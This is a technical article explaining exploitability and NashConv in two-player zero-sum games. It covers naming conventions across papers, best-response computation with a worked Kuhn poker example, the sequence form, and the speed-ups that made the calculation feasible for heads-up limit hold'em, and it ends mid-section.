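# Exploitability: measuring how much a fixed policy can lose to its worst opponent in two-player games

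## What is exploitability, and what does a value of it mean?

In game theory, exploitability measures how much a player using a fixed policy can expect to lose against the opponent best suited to beat that policy. A policy (often called a "strategy") gives the probability of each action in every situation the player can face. Exploitability is expressed in the game's units, such as chips in poker or points in a board game, and lower is better. If it is zero and the two players take each seat equally often, no opponent can expect to profit in the long run, even one who has read the whole policy in advance.

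Most work on exploitability comes from people who build game-playing programs, especially poker programs. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, describe two ways to evaluate such a program. Its builders can enter it in a tournament, which is by far the more common choice, or they can compute the most it could lose to any opponent. Tournament results are noisy and can be cyclic, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. They also depend on which opponents entered, while the worst-case loss depends only on the policy and the rules of the game.

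### Games, policies and best responses

A two-player game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss. Chess is zero-sum when a win counts 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and so is two-player poker when the house takes no fee. The players occupy different positions, such as first and second mover, and the rules may favour one of them. Game theorists usually treat random events, such as the deal of the cards, as the moves of an extra participant with known probabilities and no interest in the result.

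In poker, players act without seeing all the cards. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with Kuhn poker, a game with three cards. A player who holds the queen knows that the opponent has either the jack or the king, but not which. These are two different states of the game, but the player has to treat them alike because nothing they have seen distinguishes them. A group of states that a player can't tell apart is called an information set (or, in much of the machine-learning literature, an information state). A policy's action probabilities are the same for every state in an information set. In chess, every information set contains a single state, so the distinction makes no difference. It matters a great deal in heads-up limit Texas hold'em, the two-player form of the game with fixed bet sizes, where Bowling and colleagues count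 about 3.16 × 10¹⁷ states but only 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points. Researchers normally also assume perfect recall, meaning that a player never forgets what they saw or did earlier in the game.

The probabilities a policy assigns to actions are an essential part of it. Someone who always opens with rock in rock-paper-scissors will lose every game to an opponent who has noticed. An opponent can also exploit a poker player who never bluffs, though less drastically.

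A policy profile is a pair of policies, one for each position. Poker players swap positions after every game, so a poker program needs one policy for when it is the dealer and another for when it is not, which makes the program a profile. π₁ is the policy in the first position and π₂ is the policy in the second. Once both are fixed, the outcome depends only on chance, and averaging over the possible outcomes by their probability gives each side's expected payoff, u₁(π₁, π₂) and u₂(π₁, π₂). In a zero-sum game, these payoffs always add up to zero.

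A best response to a fixed policy π₁, written b₂(π₁), is a policy that earns the most against it. Several policies may tie for best, and at least one of them is deterministic, because a mixture of actions cannot earn more on average than the best action in it. In a small game, we can find a best response by traversing the game tree. The best responder knows every probability in π₁, but does not see the opponent's private cards or know in advance how the opponent's random choices will turn out.

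### The game value and Nash equilibrium

Suppose the first player has to announce a policy before the second player picks one. The second player will choose a best response, so the sensible announcement is the policy whose worst case is the least bad. Suppose instead that the second player has to announce first. It looks as though whoever announces must be at a disadvantage. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that in two-player zero-sum games the disadvantage disappears once players may randomise. This is the minimax theorem:

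v₁ = max over π₁ of min over π₂ of u₁(π₁, π₂) = min over π₂ of max over π₁ of u₁(π₁, π₂)

The game value for the first position, v₁, is that position's expected result when both sides play optimally. An optimal policy for the first position gets at least v₁ on average, whatever the opponent does. The value for the second position is v₂ = −v₁.

Rock-paper-scissors has a value of 0 because the two positions are identical, but other games can have nonzero values. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, give the values of several games in which moving first is an advantage. Phantom tic-tac-toe, where players do not see each other's marks, has a value of about 0.67 for the first player. A three-by-three version of the board game Hex with the same concealment has a value of 1, a certain win. In limit hold'em the dealer has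 the advantage, which Bowling and colleagues place between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/g, or thousandths of a big blind per game. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. Other papers write mb/g or mbb/h for the same unit.

A Nash equilibrium is a policy profile in which neither player can gain by changing policy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, a profile is an equilibrium exactly when both of its policies are optimal, and every equilibrium has the same expected payoffs, called the game values. This makes equilibrium a practical target, because a player can use their half of one without knowing the opponent's policy. A profile that falls short of equilibrium is called an ε-equilibrium if neither player can gain more than ε by changing policy alone.

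### From one policy's loss to a profile's exploitability

The loss of a single policy compares its worst case with the game value. For the first position,

δ₁ = v₁ − u₁(π₁, b₂(π₁))

and likewise for the second. Subtracting from the game value removes the handicap or advantage of the position itself. A player who moves second in the concealed game of Hex will lose to perfect play whatever they do, and it would be odd to blame their policy for it. In fact every second-position policy in that game has a loss of exactly zero, good or bad, because none of them can do worse than the value already allows. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) has the same definition in words: how much worse a policy does against a best response than an equilibrium policy would do against a best response.

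There is an obvious snag, which is that the formula needs v₁. For a large game nobody knows the value, and finding it is about as hard as solving the game. Johanson and colleagues get round this by scoring both positions together. Add up the two losses:

δ₁ + δ₂ = v₁ − u₁(π₁, b₂(π₁)) + v₂ − u₂(b₁(π₂), π₂)

The game values cancel, because v₂ = −v₁. What remains is two expected payoffs with minus signs, and in a zero-sum game a player's payoff with a minus sign is simply the opponent's payoff. So

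δ₁ + δ₂ = u₂(π₁, b₂(π₁)) + u₁(b₁(π₂), π₂)

The right-hand side is the sum of what the two best responses win, one from each position, so anyone who can calculate the best responses can calculate it. This sum is called NashConv, and exploitability is half of it. Rudolph and colleagues describe exploitability as the expected return of a worst-case opponent who plays each position in half the games.

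The sum is never negative, because a best response always earns at least the game value of its position. It is zero only if both losses are zero, in which case both policies are optimal and the profile is a Nash equilibrium.

*OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a widely used software library for research on games, defines NashConv differently. It adds up what each player would gain by switching from their current policy to a best response, which for the first player is u₁(b₁(π₂), π₂) − u₁(π₁, π₂). The payoffs of the original profile cancel in the sum, just as the game values did, so the total is the same. *OpenSpiel* also covers games in which the payoffs add up to a constant k instead of zero, by subtracting k from the sum of the best-response payoffs before halving.

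The individual terms differ, however, because a flaw in π₁ raises the loss of the first player but the gain available to the second. Finding out which half of a poker program is weak therefore requires the losses, and calculating them requires the game value.

NashConv is also called the "duality gap", a term from optimisation theory. For any profile, the payoff u₁(b₁(π₂), π₂) is at least the game value v₁, and u₁(π₁, b₂(π₁)) is at most v₁. These two payoffs therefore bound the unknown game value, and NashConv is the distance between them. Bowling and colleagues used these bounds to obtain their range for limit hold'em. Their computed profile had an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g, so its two best-response results fixed the dealer's value to within an interval of about 2 mbb/g, twice the exploitability.

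### A biased player of rock-paper-scissors

Take rock-paper-scissors at one point a game, and a player who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always answers with rock ties against rock, loses to paper and beats scissors, for an average of 0. Always scissors beats the quarter of paper and loses to the half of rock, for an average of −1/4. Always paper beats rock half the time and loses to scissors a quarter of the time:

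1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4

Any mixture of the three moves earns an average of between −1/4 and 1/4 of a point per game. The best response is therefore to play paper every time, which earns 1/4. The game value is 0, so the biased policy's loss is 1/4. A program that plays this policy in both seats has a NashConv of 1/2 and an exploitability of 1/4.

The calculation works for any policy in this game. If the player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, an opponent who always plays paper earns r − s on average, one who always plays scissors earns p − r, and one who always plays rock earns s − p. Exploitability is the largest of these three values. They add up to zero, so the largest is zero only when all three are, which requires r = p = s. The uniform policy, which plays each choice a third of the time, is therefore the only policy with exploitability 0. A player who always makes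 the same choice has exploitability 1, the maximum in this game.

Two features of this example also appear in much larger games. First, the best response is itself highly exploitable, since always playing paper loses every game to always playing scissors. Second, opponents who aren't looking for the bias may never profit from it. A uniform player and a copy of the biased player both break even against the biased player on average, so results against those two would not reveal the bias.

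### Why the same policy can score 750 or 1,500

Papers do not use consistent names for the definitions above, so published values for the same policy can differ. In poker, a player who always folds loses whatever forced bet they have posted. *OpenHoldem* (2020) explains that this is 1,000 mbb as the big blind and 500 mbb as the small blind, or 750 mbb per game on average. Johanson and colleagues accordingly list the exploitability of always folding in limit hold'em as 750, while *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) lists it as 1,500. For always calling, the two papers list 1,163 and 2,330.

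Timbers and colleagues define exploitability as the halved sum, but their table reports NashConv and is correctly labelled as such. Anyone who compares a figure from one paper with a figure from another may therefore be comparing different measures. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel*, a 2021 reproduction study, found that some of the original results used one measure and some the other, and converted them all to the halved sum before comparing them.

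Other papers change the meaning of the word. Martin and Sandholm (2025), in *ApproxED*, treat exploitability and NashConv as synonyms for the full sum. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) and *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2020) also use the full sum without halving it. Kubíček and Lisý (2025), in *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games*, mean the loss of one policy in one position. In October 2026, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, defined it as the largest gain available to any single player. Their games need not be zero-sum, so they can't interpret the halved sum as a best response's winnings.

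Limit hold'em is useful for comparing the four because its game value is known. The dealer posts the small blind. If we take the dealer's value as 88.7 mbb, the middle of the known range, always folding as dealer has a loss of 88.7 + 500, or about 589 mbb. In the other position, the game value is −88.7 and the worst case is −1,000, so the loss is about 911. The two losses sum to 1,500, and any error in the 88.7 cancels.

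The gains from switching are different. If two players who always fold meet, the dealer acts first, folds, and loses 500. By raising instead, the dealer would win the other player's 1,000, an improvement of 1,500. The other player already wins the dealer's 500 and can't gain any more by switching. The total is again 1,500, but split into 1,500 and 0.

| Meaning of "exploitability" | Used by | Always folding in limit hold'em (mbb/g) | Biased rock-paper-scissors in both positions |
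|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of one policy | Kubíček and Lisý | 589 as dealer, 911 otherwise | 1/4 |
| Half the sum over both positions | Johanson and colleagues, Rudolph and colleagues | 750 | 1/4 |
| Full sum over both positions | Martin and Sandholm | 1,500 | 1/2 |
| Largest gain open to one player | Adalat and colleagues | 1,500 | 1/4 |

From here on, exploitability means the halved sum, NashConv means the full sum, and the loss of a policy refers to one position only. If a paper does not state its convention clearly but reports a value for always folding in limit hold'em, that value can help identify the convention. A value of 750 indicates the halved sum, while 1,500 could be either the full sum or the largest gain available to one player.

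The meaning of ε in an ε-equilibrium also varies. It usually bounds the larger of the two gains, which is between half of NashConv and all of it. Two players who always fold have an exploitability of 750, but their profile is only a 1,500-equilibrium. The convergence paper from 2022 applies ε to the sum of the gains instead. The difference hardly matters in practice for profiles very close to optimal, but a factor of two can reverse the order when comparing two middling programs.

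### Reading a value above zero

Exploitability is an upper limit on a program's average loss. A program with an exploitability of 100 mbb/g will lose at most 100 mbb/g on average to any opponent, provided the players alternate positions. If all of its weakness is in one position, its loss there could be as much as 200 mbb/g, measured from the game value.

Johanson and colleagues quote a rule of thumb among poker professionals that a strong player should aim to win at least 50 mbb/g. They also give exact exploitability figures for crude policies: 750 mbb/g for always folding, 1,163 for always calling, 2,407 for choosing between calling and raising by coin flip, and 3,698 for always raising. The 750 figure is a natural yardstick in this game, because a policy that scores above it loses more to its worst opponent than it would by folding every hand. Values from different games can't be compared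 in this way, because a quarter of a point in rock-paper-scissors has no fixed relation to a quarter of a big blind in poker.

Exploitability does not measure how likely an actual opponent is to win the maximum amount. Computing a best response requires the complete policy, and Johanson and colleagues thought it unlikely that an adversary without that knowledge could win the full amount from the poker programs they measured. Their view is reasonable for a card game between strangers, but it is less reassuring when the opponent can study a copy of the program or play it as often as they like.

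### What zero guarantees

A policy with a loss of zero does at least as well as the game value on average against any opponent, whatever the opponent's skill, knowledge or motives. If a program has such a policy for each position and plays both positions equally often, no opponent can do better than tie with it in expectation. The proof requires a two-player zero-sum game, because an equilibrium policy does not give this guarantee with three or more players.

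The guarantee applies to average results, so luck can still decide any given match. It is also relative to the game value, which may be negative. An optimal player in limit hold'em who was never the dealer would lose about 89 mbb/g to an equally good opponent, but their loss relative to the game value would still be zero.

A policy with exploitability 0 does not necessarily win much. Uniform play in rock-paper-scissors has exploitability 0, but against someone who always chooses rock it wins a third of the games, loses a third and ties the rest. Always choosing paper would win every game. Optimal policies do better in poker because many mistakes there lose money against any opponent, but they still aren't designed to exploit a particular opponent's habits. Doing that usually means departing from optimal play and becoming exploitable in turn. In the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition,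 the program PULPO gave up safety for better results against weak opponents. Its exploitability was 399 mbb/g, compared with 135 for the least exploitable program that Johanson and colleagues measured from the same competition, and it won the event that ranked entrants by how much they won from the whole field.

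## How is a best response computed exactly in a small game?

Fixing one player's policy turns a two-player game into a one-player decision problem. That player's choices become random events with known probabilities, like the deal of the cards. The other player, the responder, only has to find the actions with the highest average payoff. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents such a problem as a tree that alternates between decision points, where the responder acts, and observation points, where the responder learns something about what chance or the opponent has done.

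In poker, the responder learns about the opponent's hand mostly indirectly. For example, if the fixed policy always bets with a king and never with a queen, a bet rules out the queen.

Because at least one best response is deterministic, we could in principle find one by listing every deterministic policy, calculating what each earns, and keeping the best. This is manageable in Kuhn poker, where Harold Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* counted 27 deterministic policies for the first player and 64 for the second. It is infeasible even in Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and two betting rounds. Leduc has only 288 information sets, but Bowling and colleagues put its number of deterministic policies above 10⁸⁶. The standard algorithm avoids listing whole policies by choosing an action at each information set separately.

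### The algorithm

Johanson and colleagues describe the calculation as a recursive walk through the game, down to the end states and back up to the start.

1. On the way down, keep track of each state's reach probability. This is the probability of all the chance events on the path to that state, multiplied by the probability that the opponent takes the actions on that path. Leave out the responder's own actions.
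2. At each end state, multiply the responder's payoff by the reach probability.
3. On the way back up, add the values of the branches wherever chance or the opponent acts. These values need no further weighting, because the reach probabilities already include how likely each branch is.
4. At each of the responder's information sets, add up the value of each action over all the states in the set. Keep the action with the largest total and pass that total up.
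5. The total at the start of the game is the expected payoff of a best response, and the actions kept along the way are the best response itself.

In symbols, let w(z) be the reach probability of an end state z and u(z) the responder's payoff there. The value of taking action a at information set I is

V(I, a) = Σ w(z) u(z) + Σ V(I′)

and the value of the information set is V(I) = max over a of V(I, a). The first sum covers the end states that can follow a without another decision by the responder. The second covers the responder's information sets that can come next.

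A poker player normally reasons from beliefs, such as "given this bet, the opponent has a king two times in three". Dividing the reach probabilities at an information set by their total gives those beliefs. The algorithm skips this division because it would scale the value of every action at that set by the same factor, leaving the ranking of the actions unchanged.

The calculation can leave out the responder's own probabilities for a similar reason. Under perfect recall, all the states in an information set follow the same earlier actions by the responder, so including those probabilities would also multiply everything by the same factor. They aren't known yet anyway, because the calculation works backward from the last decisions.

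As the algorithm walks down the game tree, it can multiply each new probability into a running product. Johanson and colleagues recommend this over recalculating the whole product at every end state, because a large policy may take up many gigabytes on disk, and looking up its probabilities is slow.

Calculating exploitability takes two such walks, one with the responder in each position.

### Kuhn poker, worked in full

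Each player puts in an ante of 1 and receives one card from a deck of jack, queen and king. The first player checks (passes without betting) or bets 1. After a bet, the second player either folds and loses the ante or calls by matching the bet, in which case the higher card wins 2. After a check, the second player can also check, in which case the higher card wins 1, or can bet 1. The first player then folds or calls that bet. There are six equally likely deals and five ways the betting can go, which gives 30 end states.

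Suppose both players bet or call only with the king. With any other card, they check when they can and fold to a bet. A cautious beginner might adopt this policy, which never bluffs and never calls with a losing hand.

When the responder is in the first position and holds the jack, the opponent has the queen or the king, and each of these deals has probability 1/6. The responder's last decision comes after the responder has checked and the opponent has bet. The fixed policy always bets with the king and never with the queen, so the reach probabilities are 1/6 for the king and 0 for the queen. Folding is worth −1/6 and calling is worth −2/6, so the responder folds.

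At the first decision, if the responder checks with the jack, the opponent also checks with the queen and wins the showdown (−1/6), but bets with the king, and the responder folds (−1/6). Checking is therefore worth −2/6. If the responder bets, the opponent folds the queen (+1/6) and calls with the king (−2/6). Betting is worth −1/6, so the best response bluffs with the jack.

The same steps give the values for the other two cards. All the totals in this table are in sixths.

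| Responder's card (first position) | Value of betting | Value of checking | Best choice | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | +1 − 2 = −1 | −1 − 1 = −2 | Bet | −1 |
| Queen | +1 − 2 = −1 | +1 − 1 = 0 | Check, then fold to a bet | 0 |
| King | +1 + 1 = 2 | +1 + 1 = 2 | Either | 2 |

The values add up to 1, so a best response in the first position earns 1/6 of a chip per game.

With the king, the responder can also check and then face a bet, but this opponent bets only with a king. Both reach probabilities at that information set are therefore zero, and so are the values of calling and folding. A best response could fold the king there without losing anything against this opponent. Best responses can contain such absurd moves in situations that never arise against the fixed policy.

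In the second position, the responder has two information sets for each card, one after a check and one after a bet. The first player's fixed policy always bets the king and never bets anything else, so the betting gives away a good deal. A responder who holds the jack and sees a check knows that the other card is the queen, and also knows that the queen will fold to a bet. Again in sixths:

| Responder's card (second position) | After a check | After a bet | Value |
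|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Bet, queen folds: +1 | Fold to the king: −1 | 0 |
| Queen | Bet or check against the jack: +1 | Fold to the king: −1 | 0 |
| King | Bet or check against jack or queen: +2 | Never happens: 0 | 2 |

A best response in the second position therefore earns 2/6, or 1/3.

NashConv is 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2, and exploitability is 1/4 of a chip per game. Kuhn's payoff table for this game, which multiplies every entry by six to avoid fractions, gives the same results. The first player's best entry against the second player's king-only policy is 1, or 1/6 of a chip. Against the first player's king-only policy, the second player can limit the first player to −2, which is a gain of 1/3 of a chip for the second player.

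Kuhn also found the game value, which is −1/18 for the first player, so we can work out the loss of each policy separately. The second player could have expected 1/18 with optimal play but gets −1/6 against a best response, a loss of 4/18. The first player could have expected −1/18 but gets −1/3, a loss of 5/18. The losses add up to 9/18, or 1/2, as before.

If the two king-only policies play each other, the higher card wins exactly 1 in every deal. Each player has the higher card in three of the six deals, so the average result is 0. The match looks even, although each policy loses heavily to a single well-chosen bluff.

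### Choosing an action for a card the responder can't see

The most common mistake in this calculation is to take the maximum at each state of the game instead of at each information set. People used to chess programs can easily make this mistake because the two are the same in chess. In poker, it lets the responder choose one action when the opponent has the queen and another when the opponent has the king, as if the responder could see the opponent's card.

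In the first position, a responder who can see the cards bluffs with the jack against the queen, winning 1, and checks and folds it against the king, losing 1. The jack's total is then 0 instead of −1. The queen and king still total 0 and 2, so the average over the six deals is 2/6, or 1/3, twice the correct value of 1/6.

The same mistake makes no difference in the second position here, because the first player's betting already separates the king from the other cards and seeing the opponent's card adds nothing useful. Someone who tested their program only in that position would get the correct 1/3 and might conclude that it works, even though it would compute the exploitability as 1/3 instead of 1/4.

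The error is larger for good policies. Kuhn found that the second player has a single optimal policy, apart from the obvious plays with the king. It bets the jack a third of the time after a check, and calls with the queen a third of the time after a bet. A correct best response to it earns the game value of −1/18. The faulty calculation, which lets the responder see the cards, gives 1/3, the same score it gives the poor king-only policy.

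DeepMind's *best_response.py* (2019), part of the OpenSpiel library, first groups the states by information set. For each set, it picks the action with the largest total value across the states, weighting each state by its reach probability, and uses that action in every state of the set. A good test of such a program is to run it on a known equilibrium, for which the exploitability should be zero.

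### What the calculation costs

The algorithm visits each state once, so the work grows in direct proportion to the size of the game tree. In Kuhn poker, a complete walk covers 55 nodes: the deal, 24 states in which a player must act, and 30 end states. The trees of real games are so large that even one visit per state can be too many, and Johanson and colleagues had to reorganise the walk before they could use it on limit hold'em.

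Finding an equilibrium is harder because neither policy stays fixed. In Kuhn poker, the players can't reach one by taking turns switching to a best response to the other's latest policy. The first player's best response to the king-only policy bluffs with the jack every time, which the second player can exploit by calling with the queen. According to Kuhn's table, this new policy loses 1/2 to its own best response, more than the 1/3 that the first player's original policy lost. The players would keep switching policies without settling, as they do in rock-paper-scissors.

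In fictitious play, each player responds to the average of the opponent's past policies instead of the latest one. Every round requires a new best response for each player, so measuring the exploitability of one pair of policies takes about as much computation as a single round. *OpenSpiel* includes a version of fictitious play for games like poker.

### The sequence form

Linear programming can find an equilibrium directly. A linear program maximises or minimises a weighted sum of unknown quantities, subject to constraints on other weighted sums of those quantities. *A Descent-based method on the Duality Gap* (2025) explains that one linear program and its dual (a companion program with the same optimal value) are enough to solve a zero-sum game.

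The older way to set up the program gave each deterministic policy its own row or column in a table of payoffs. For Kuhn poker, this table has 27 × 64 = 1,728 entries before any simplification. Kuhn reduced it to 8 rows and 4 columns by removing policies that could not help, such as those that fold the king. Bowling and colleagues point out that the table grows exponentially with the number of information sets and is already impractical with a few dozen decision points.

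The sequence form replaces deterministic policies with sequences. A sequence is a list of one player's decisions on the way to some point in the game, such as "checked with the queen, then called". Its weight is the product of the probabilities that the player's policy gives to those decisions. A player who checks with the queen 3/4 of the time and then calls a bet with it 2/3 of the time gives this sequence a weight of 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2.

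A list of weights describes a policy only if it meets two conditions. The empty sequence, in which the player has not acted yet, must have weight 1. At every information set, the weights of the sequences that continue from it must add up to the weight of the sequence that leads there. In the example, "checked, then called" has weight 1/2 and "checked, then folded" has weight 1/4, which add up to the 3/4 for checking. An action's probability is the weight of the sequence ending in that action divided by the weight of the sequence leading to the information set, provided the latter weight is not zero.

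Each player in Kuhn poker has six information sets with two actions each, which gives 12 sequences plus the empty one. A policy is a list of 13 numbers. The payoff table has 13 × 13 entries, of which only 30 can be nonzero, one for each end state. The general reason for using this form is that its size grows linearly with the game tree (*Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation*, 2025).

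Write x for the first player's weights, y for the second player's and A for the table of payoffs multiplied by chance probabilities. The first player's expected payoff is xᵀAy. If y is fixed, Ay is just a list of numbers, and finding a best response becomes a linear program:

maximise xᵀ(Ay), subject to Ex = e and x ≥ 0

The equation Ex = e expresses the conditions on the weights. *Fast Convergence of Optimistic Gradient Ascent in Network Zero-Sum Extensive Form Games* (2022) uses this method, converting the fixed policy to sequence form and then solving a linear program, in polynomial time. The method is still used to measure exploitability. For example, *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) solves sequence-form linear programs to get exact best responses for its evaluation.

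The dual of this program is closely related to the walk through the tree. It has one unknown for each of the responder's information sets and one for the start of the game:

minimise eᵀp, subject to Eᵀp ≥ Ay

The constraints require the value of an information set to be at least the value of every action there, including what the responder can earn later. Minimising lowers each value that affects the objective until it equals the value of the best action at that information set. The tree walk finds the same maxima, so both methods give the same answer, but a general linear-programming solver does more work than necessary.

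The dual can also be extended to compute an equilibrium. The fixed weights y appear in it only as Ay, so the program stays linear if we make them unknowns too and add the conditions that y must satisfy to be a policy. Solving the extended program gives an optimal policy for the second player, one that leaves a best responder with as little as possible. For Kuhn poker, the best-response program has 7 unknowns, and the equilibrium program has 20 and an optimal value of −1/18, which is the game value.

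Carminati and colleagues credit the sequence form to Romanovskii and note that von Stengel later rediscovered it. Bowling and colleagues describe it as the first approach that could solve games with hidden information in time polynomial in their size. By 2005, Gilpin and Sandholm had used it to solve Rhode Island hold'em, an invented poker game that had 3.94 million information sets after they removed symmetries. Memory then became the obstacle, because efficient linear-programming methods need memory proportional to the square of the number of information sets. The iterative methods that replaced them for larger games need memory proportional only to the number itself.

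### Why the responder must not forget

Both the tree walk and the sequence form require the responder to have perfect recall. Suppose a responder chooses left or right, forgets the choice, and then chooses again. The payoff is 1 for two lefts, 2 for two rights, and 0 otherwise. The algorithm starts with the last decision, but the best action there depends on the first choice, which is not yet settled. Starting with the first decision doesn't help, because its best action depends on the second. Checking one decision at a time can also wrongly accept "always left", because changing either choice alone would lower the payoff from 1 to 0.

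We can try every combination when there are two decisions, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of decisions, and there is probably no general shortcut. To see why, consider a logical formula made of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause is a standard hard problem called 3-SAT.

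We can turn any 3-SAT formula into a one-player game. Chance picks a clause, and the player assigns true or false to its three variables, one at a time. The player wins 1 if any of the answers makes the clause true. At each step, the player sees only the name of the current variable and has forgotten the earlier ones. They must therefore give the same answer for a variable in every clause where it appears, so a deterministic policy is an assignment of true or false to each variable. The best policy always wins if the formula can be satisfied, and sometimes loses if it can't. A polynomial-time algorithm for finding best responses under imperfect recall would therefore also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. This makes the problem NP-hard, so no such algorithm exists unless P = NP.

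Forgetful players arise naturally in team games. Two bridge partners who agree on a joint policy in advance but can't see each other's cards are equivalent to a single player who forgets one hand whenever it is the other hand's turn. Carminati and colleagues use this equivalence to study team games, where finding an equilibrium is also NP-hard. They convert the game into one with perfect recall, so the usual methods work, but the converted game may be exponentially larger. Their more compact version of the conversion works well when each partner has little information that the other lacks.

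Only the responder needs perfect recall when measuring exploitability. Many poker programs save space by using policies that ignore some of what happened earlier in the hand. Such a policy still gives a probability for each action in every state of the full game, which is all the algorithm needs from it. The algorithm can therefore compute an exact best response to the policy in one walk through the tree.

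A player can randomise once before the game, by drawing a complete deterministic policy at random, or randomise afresh at every decision. Kuhn proved that the two are equivalent for a player with perfect recall, so measuring one kind of policy also covers the other. Without perfect recall, drawing a complete policy in advance can achieve results that randomising at each decision can't, because it coordinates decisions that the player would otherwise have to make independently.

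### The standard software

Most researchers don't need to write this code themselves. OpenSpiel includes Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em and many other games, along with code that computes exact best responses, NashConv and exploitability, and solves sequence-form linear programs. According to OpenSpiel's *open_spiel Documentation* (2026), the exploitability calculation is written in C++, and users can also call it from Python. Rudolph and colleagues have released a separate library, exp-a-spiel, for exact calculations in some larger games.

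The software must be able to query the policy at every information set. The policy can be a neural network or a table, and the faster version of the best-response code first converts it to a table. The Python version has a setting that skips branches below a chosen probability. This threshold is zero by default, and raising it speeds up the computation but makes the result inexact.

Games with simultaneous moves need to be converted so that the players take turns. *OpenSpiel* explains this with rock-paper-scissors. The first player writes down a move and places it face down, and the second player then chooses without looking. The second player's information set contains all three possible moves by the first, so nobody gains an advantage. Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, expanded simultaneous moves in this way and calculated exact NashConv over the full trees of their benchmark games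 with OpenSpiel's routine.

For the pair of king-only policies, OpenSpiel's NashConv is 0.5 and its exploitability is 0.25. The NashConv function can also return each player's possible improvement separately, as can MALib, a library built on OpenSpiel for training groups of learning agents. Here the first player can improve by 1/6 and the second by 1/3. The second player's improvement is larger because of the first player's mistakes, which is consistent with the first player's loss of 5/18 and the second's of 4/18.

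Another useful check is a policy that chooses every action with equal probability. In Kuhn poker, a best response to it earns 1/2 in the first position and 5/12 in the second, so the random policy has a NashConv of 11/12 and an exploitability of about 0.458. The cautious beginner's policy is a little over half as exploitable.

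## How was the calculation made feasible for a full poker game?

In heads-up limit Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards. Five public cards follow in three stages (three cards on the flop, one on the turn and one on the river). The players bet before the flop and again after each stage. The tree walk described above visits each state of the game only once, but even that seemed infeasible for this game. Johanson and colleagues counted 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states in 2011, and a computer visiting three billion states a second would need ten years to get through them.

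Later papers give a smaller count. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) reports 3.162 × 10¹⁷ states, and Bowling and colleagues use the same figure. The legal bets in limit hold'em don't depend on the cards, so the number of states in each round is the number of deals multiplied by the number of betting sequences. By the river there are about 5.56 × 10¹³ ways to deal the private and public cards, and 5,670 betting sequences that lead to a decision in that round. Their product is 3.154 × 10¹⁷, so nearly all of the game's states are on the river.

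The 2013 figure covers only states in which a player has to act. A tree walk must also visit the end states, and Johanson counts 5.368 × 10¹⁷ of those. The total is about 8.5 × 10¹⁷ states, which is much closer to the 2011 figure. Visiting them all at the same speed would take about nine years.

Johanson (2016), in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, dates the first poker program based on game theory to 2003 and the first victory by a program over human professionals to 2008. Nobody could measure the exploitability of either program at the time, so researchers didn't know how far they were from optimal play. The 2011 paper made this measurement possible with four accelerations that cut the calculation to 76 days on a single processor. The result is still exact because none of the accelerations uses approximation.

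### Walking the public tree

The ordinary walk handles each of the responder's possible hands separately. For each one, it looks up how likely the opponent is to have reached the current point with each of their own hands. The opponent can't see the responder's cards, so their policy gives the same probabilities whatever the responder holds, and most of these lookups are repeats.

Johanson and colleagues avoid the repeats by walking through public states instead. A public state is what the game looks like to a spectator who sees no private cards. In hold'em, it consists of the bets so far and the public cards on the table. Formally, it is a set of game states, and a division of the game into public states must meet three conditions:

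- States in the same information set belong to the same public state, because both players know anything that is public.
- States in different public states never lead to the same public state later, so the public states form a tree.
- No public state contains both finished and unfinished games.

The walk passes a list (a vector) of the opponent's reach probabilities down this tree, with one entry for each hand the opponent could have. It passes a vector of values back up, with one entry for each hand the responder could have. The algorithm adds and compares these vectors as the ordinary walk does with single values, choosing the best action for each hand separately.

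After the deal, Kuhn poker has 54 states but only nine public states, four in which a player must act and five in which the game is over. In this example, the second player again bets or calls only with the king. The first player's values are written in sixths of a chip, in the order jack, queen, king.

If the responder checks and the opponent bets, the opponent must have the king. Folding is then worth (−1, −1, 0) and calling is worth (−2, −2, 0), so the best choices give (−1, −1, 0), where the final entry is zero because the two players can't both have the king. If the opponent checks instead, they have the jack or the queen, and the showdown is worth (−1, 1, 2). Adding the two vectors gives (−2, 0, 2) for checking. The same method gives (−1, −1, 2) for betting. Taking the larger value for each card gives (−1, 0, 2), which adds up to 1, or 1/6 of a chip per game. This matches the earlier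 result and handles all three cards in one walk.

The new method changes only the order of the arithmetic. A hold'em player can have any of 1,326 two-card hands, so the new order can avoid up to 1,325 of every 1,326 lookups. Lookups took only part of the computing time, however, and Johanson and colleagues estimate that the actual speed-up was about 110-fold.

Several algorithms for finding equilibria later used the same walk. Johanson lists four of them in his thesis, including the one that solved limit hold'em.

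### Comparing hands in sorted order

At a showdown on the river, 47 cards are not on the table, so each player could have any of 1,081 hands. Comparing every hand of the responder with every hand of the opponent would take more than a million comparisons, and the algorithm would have to repeat them at every showdown in the public tree.

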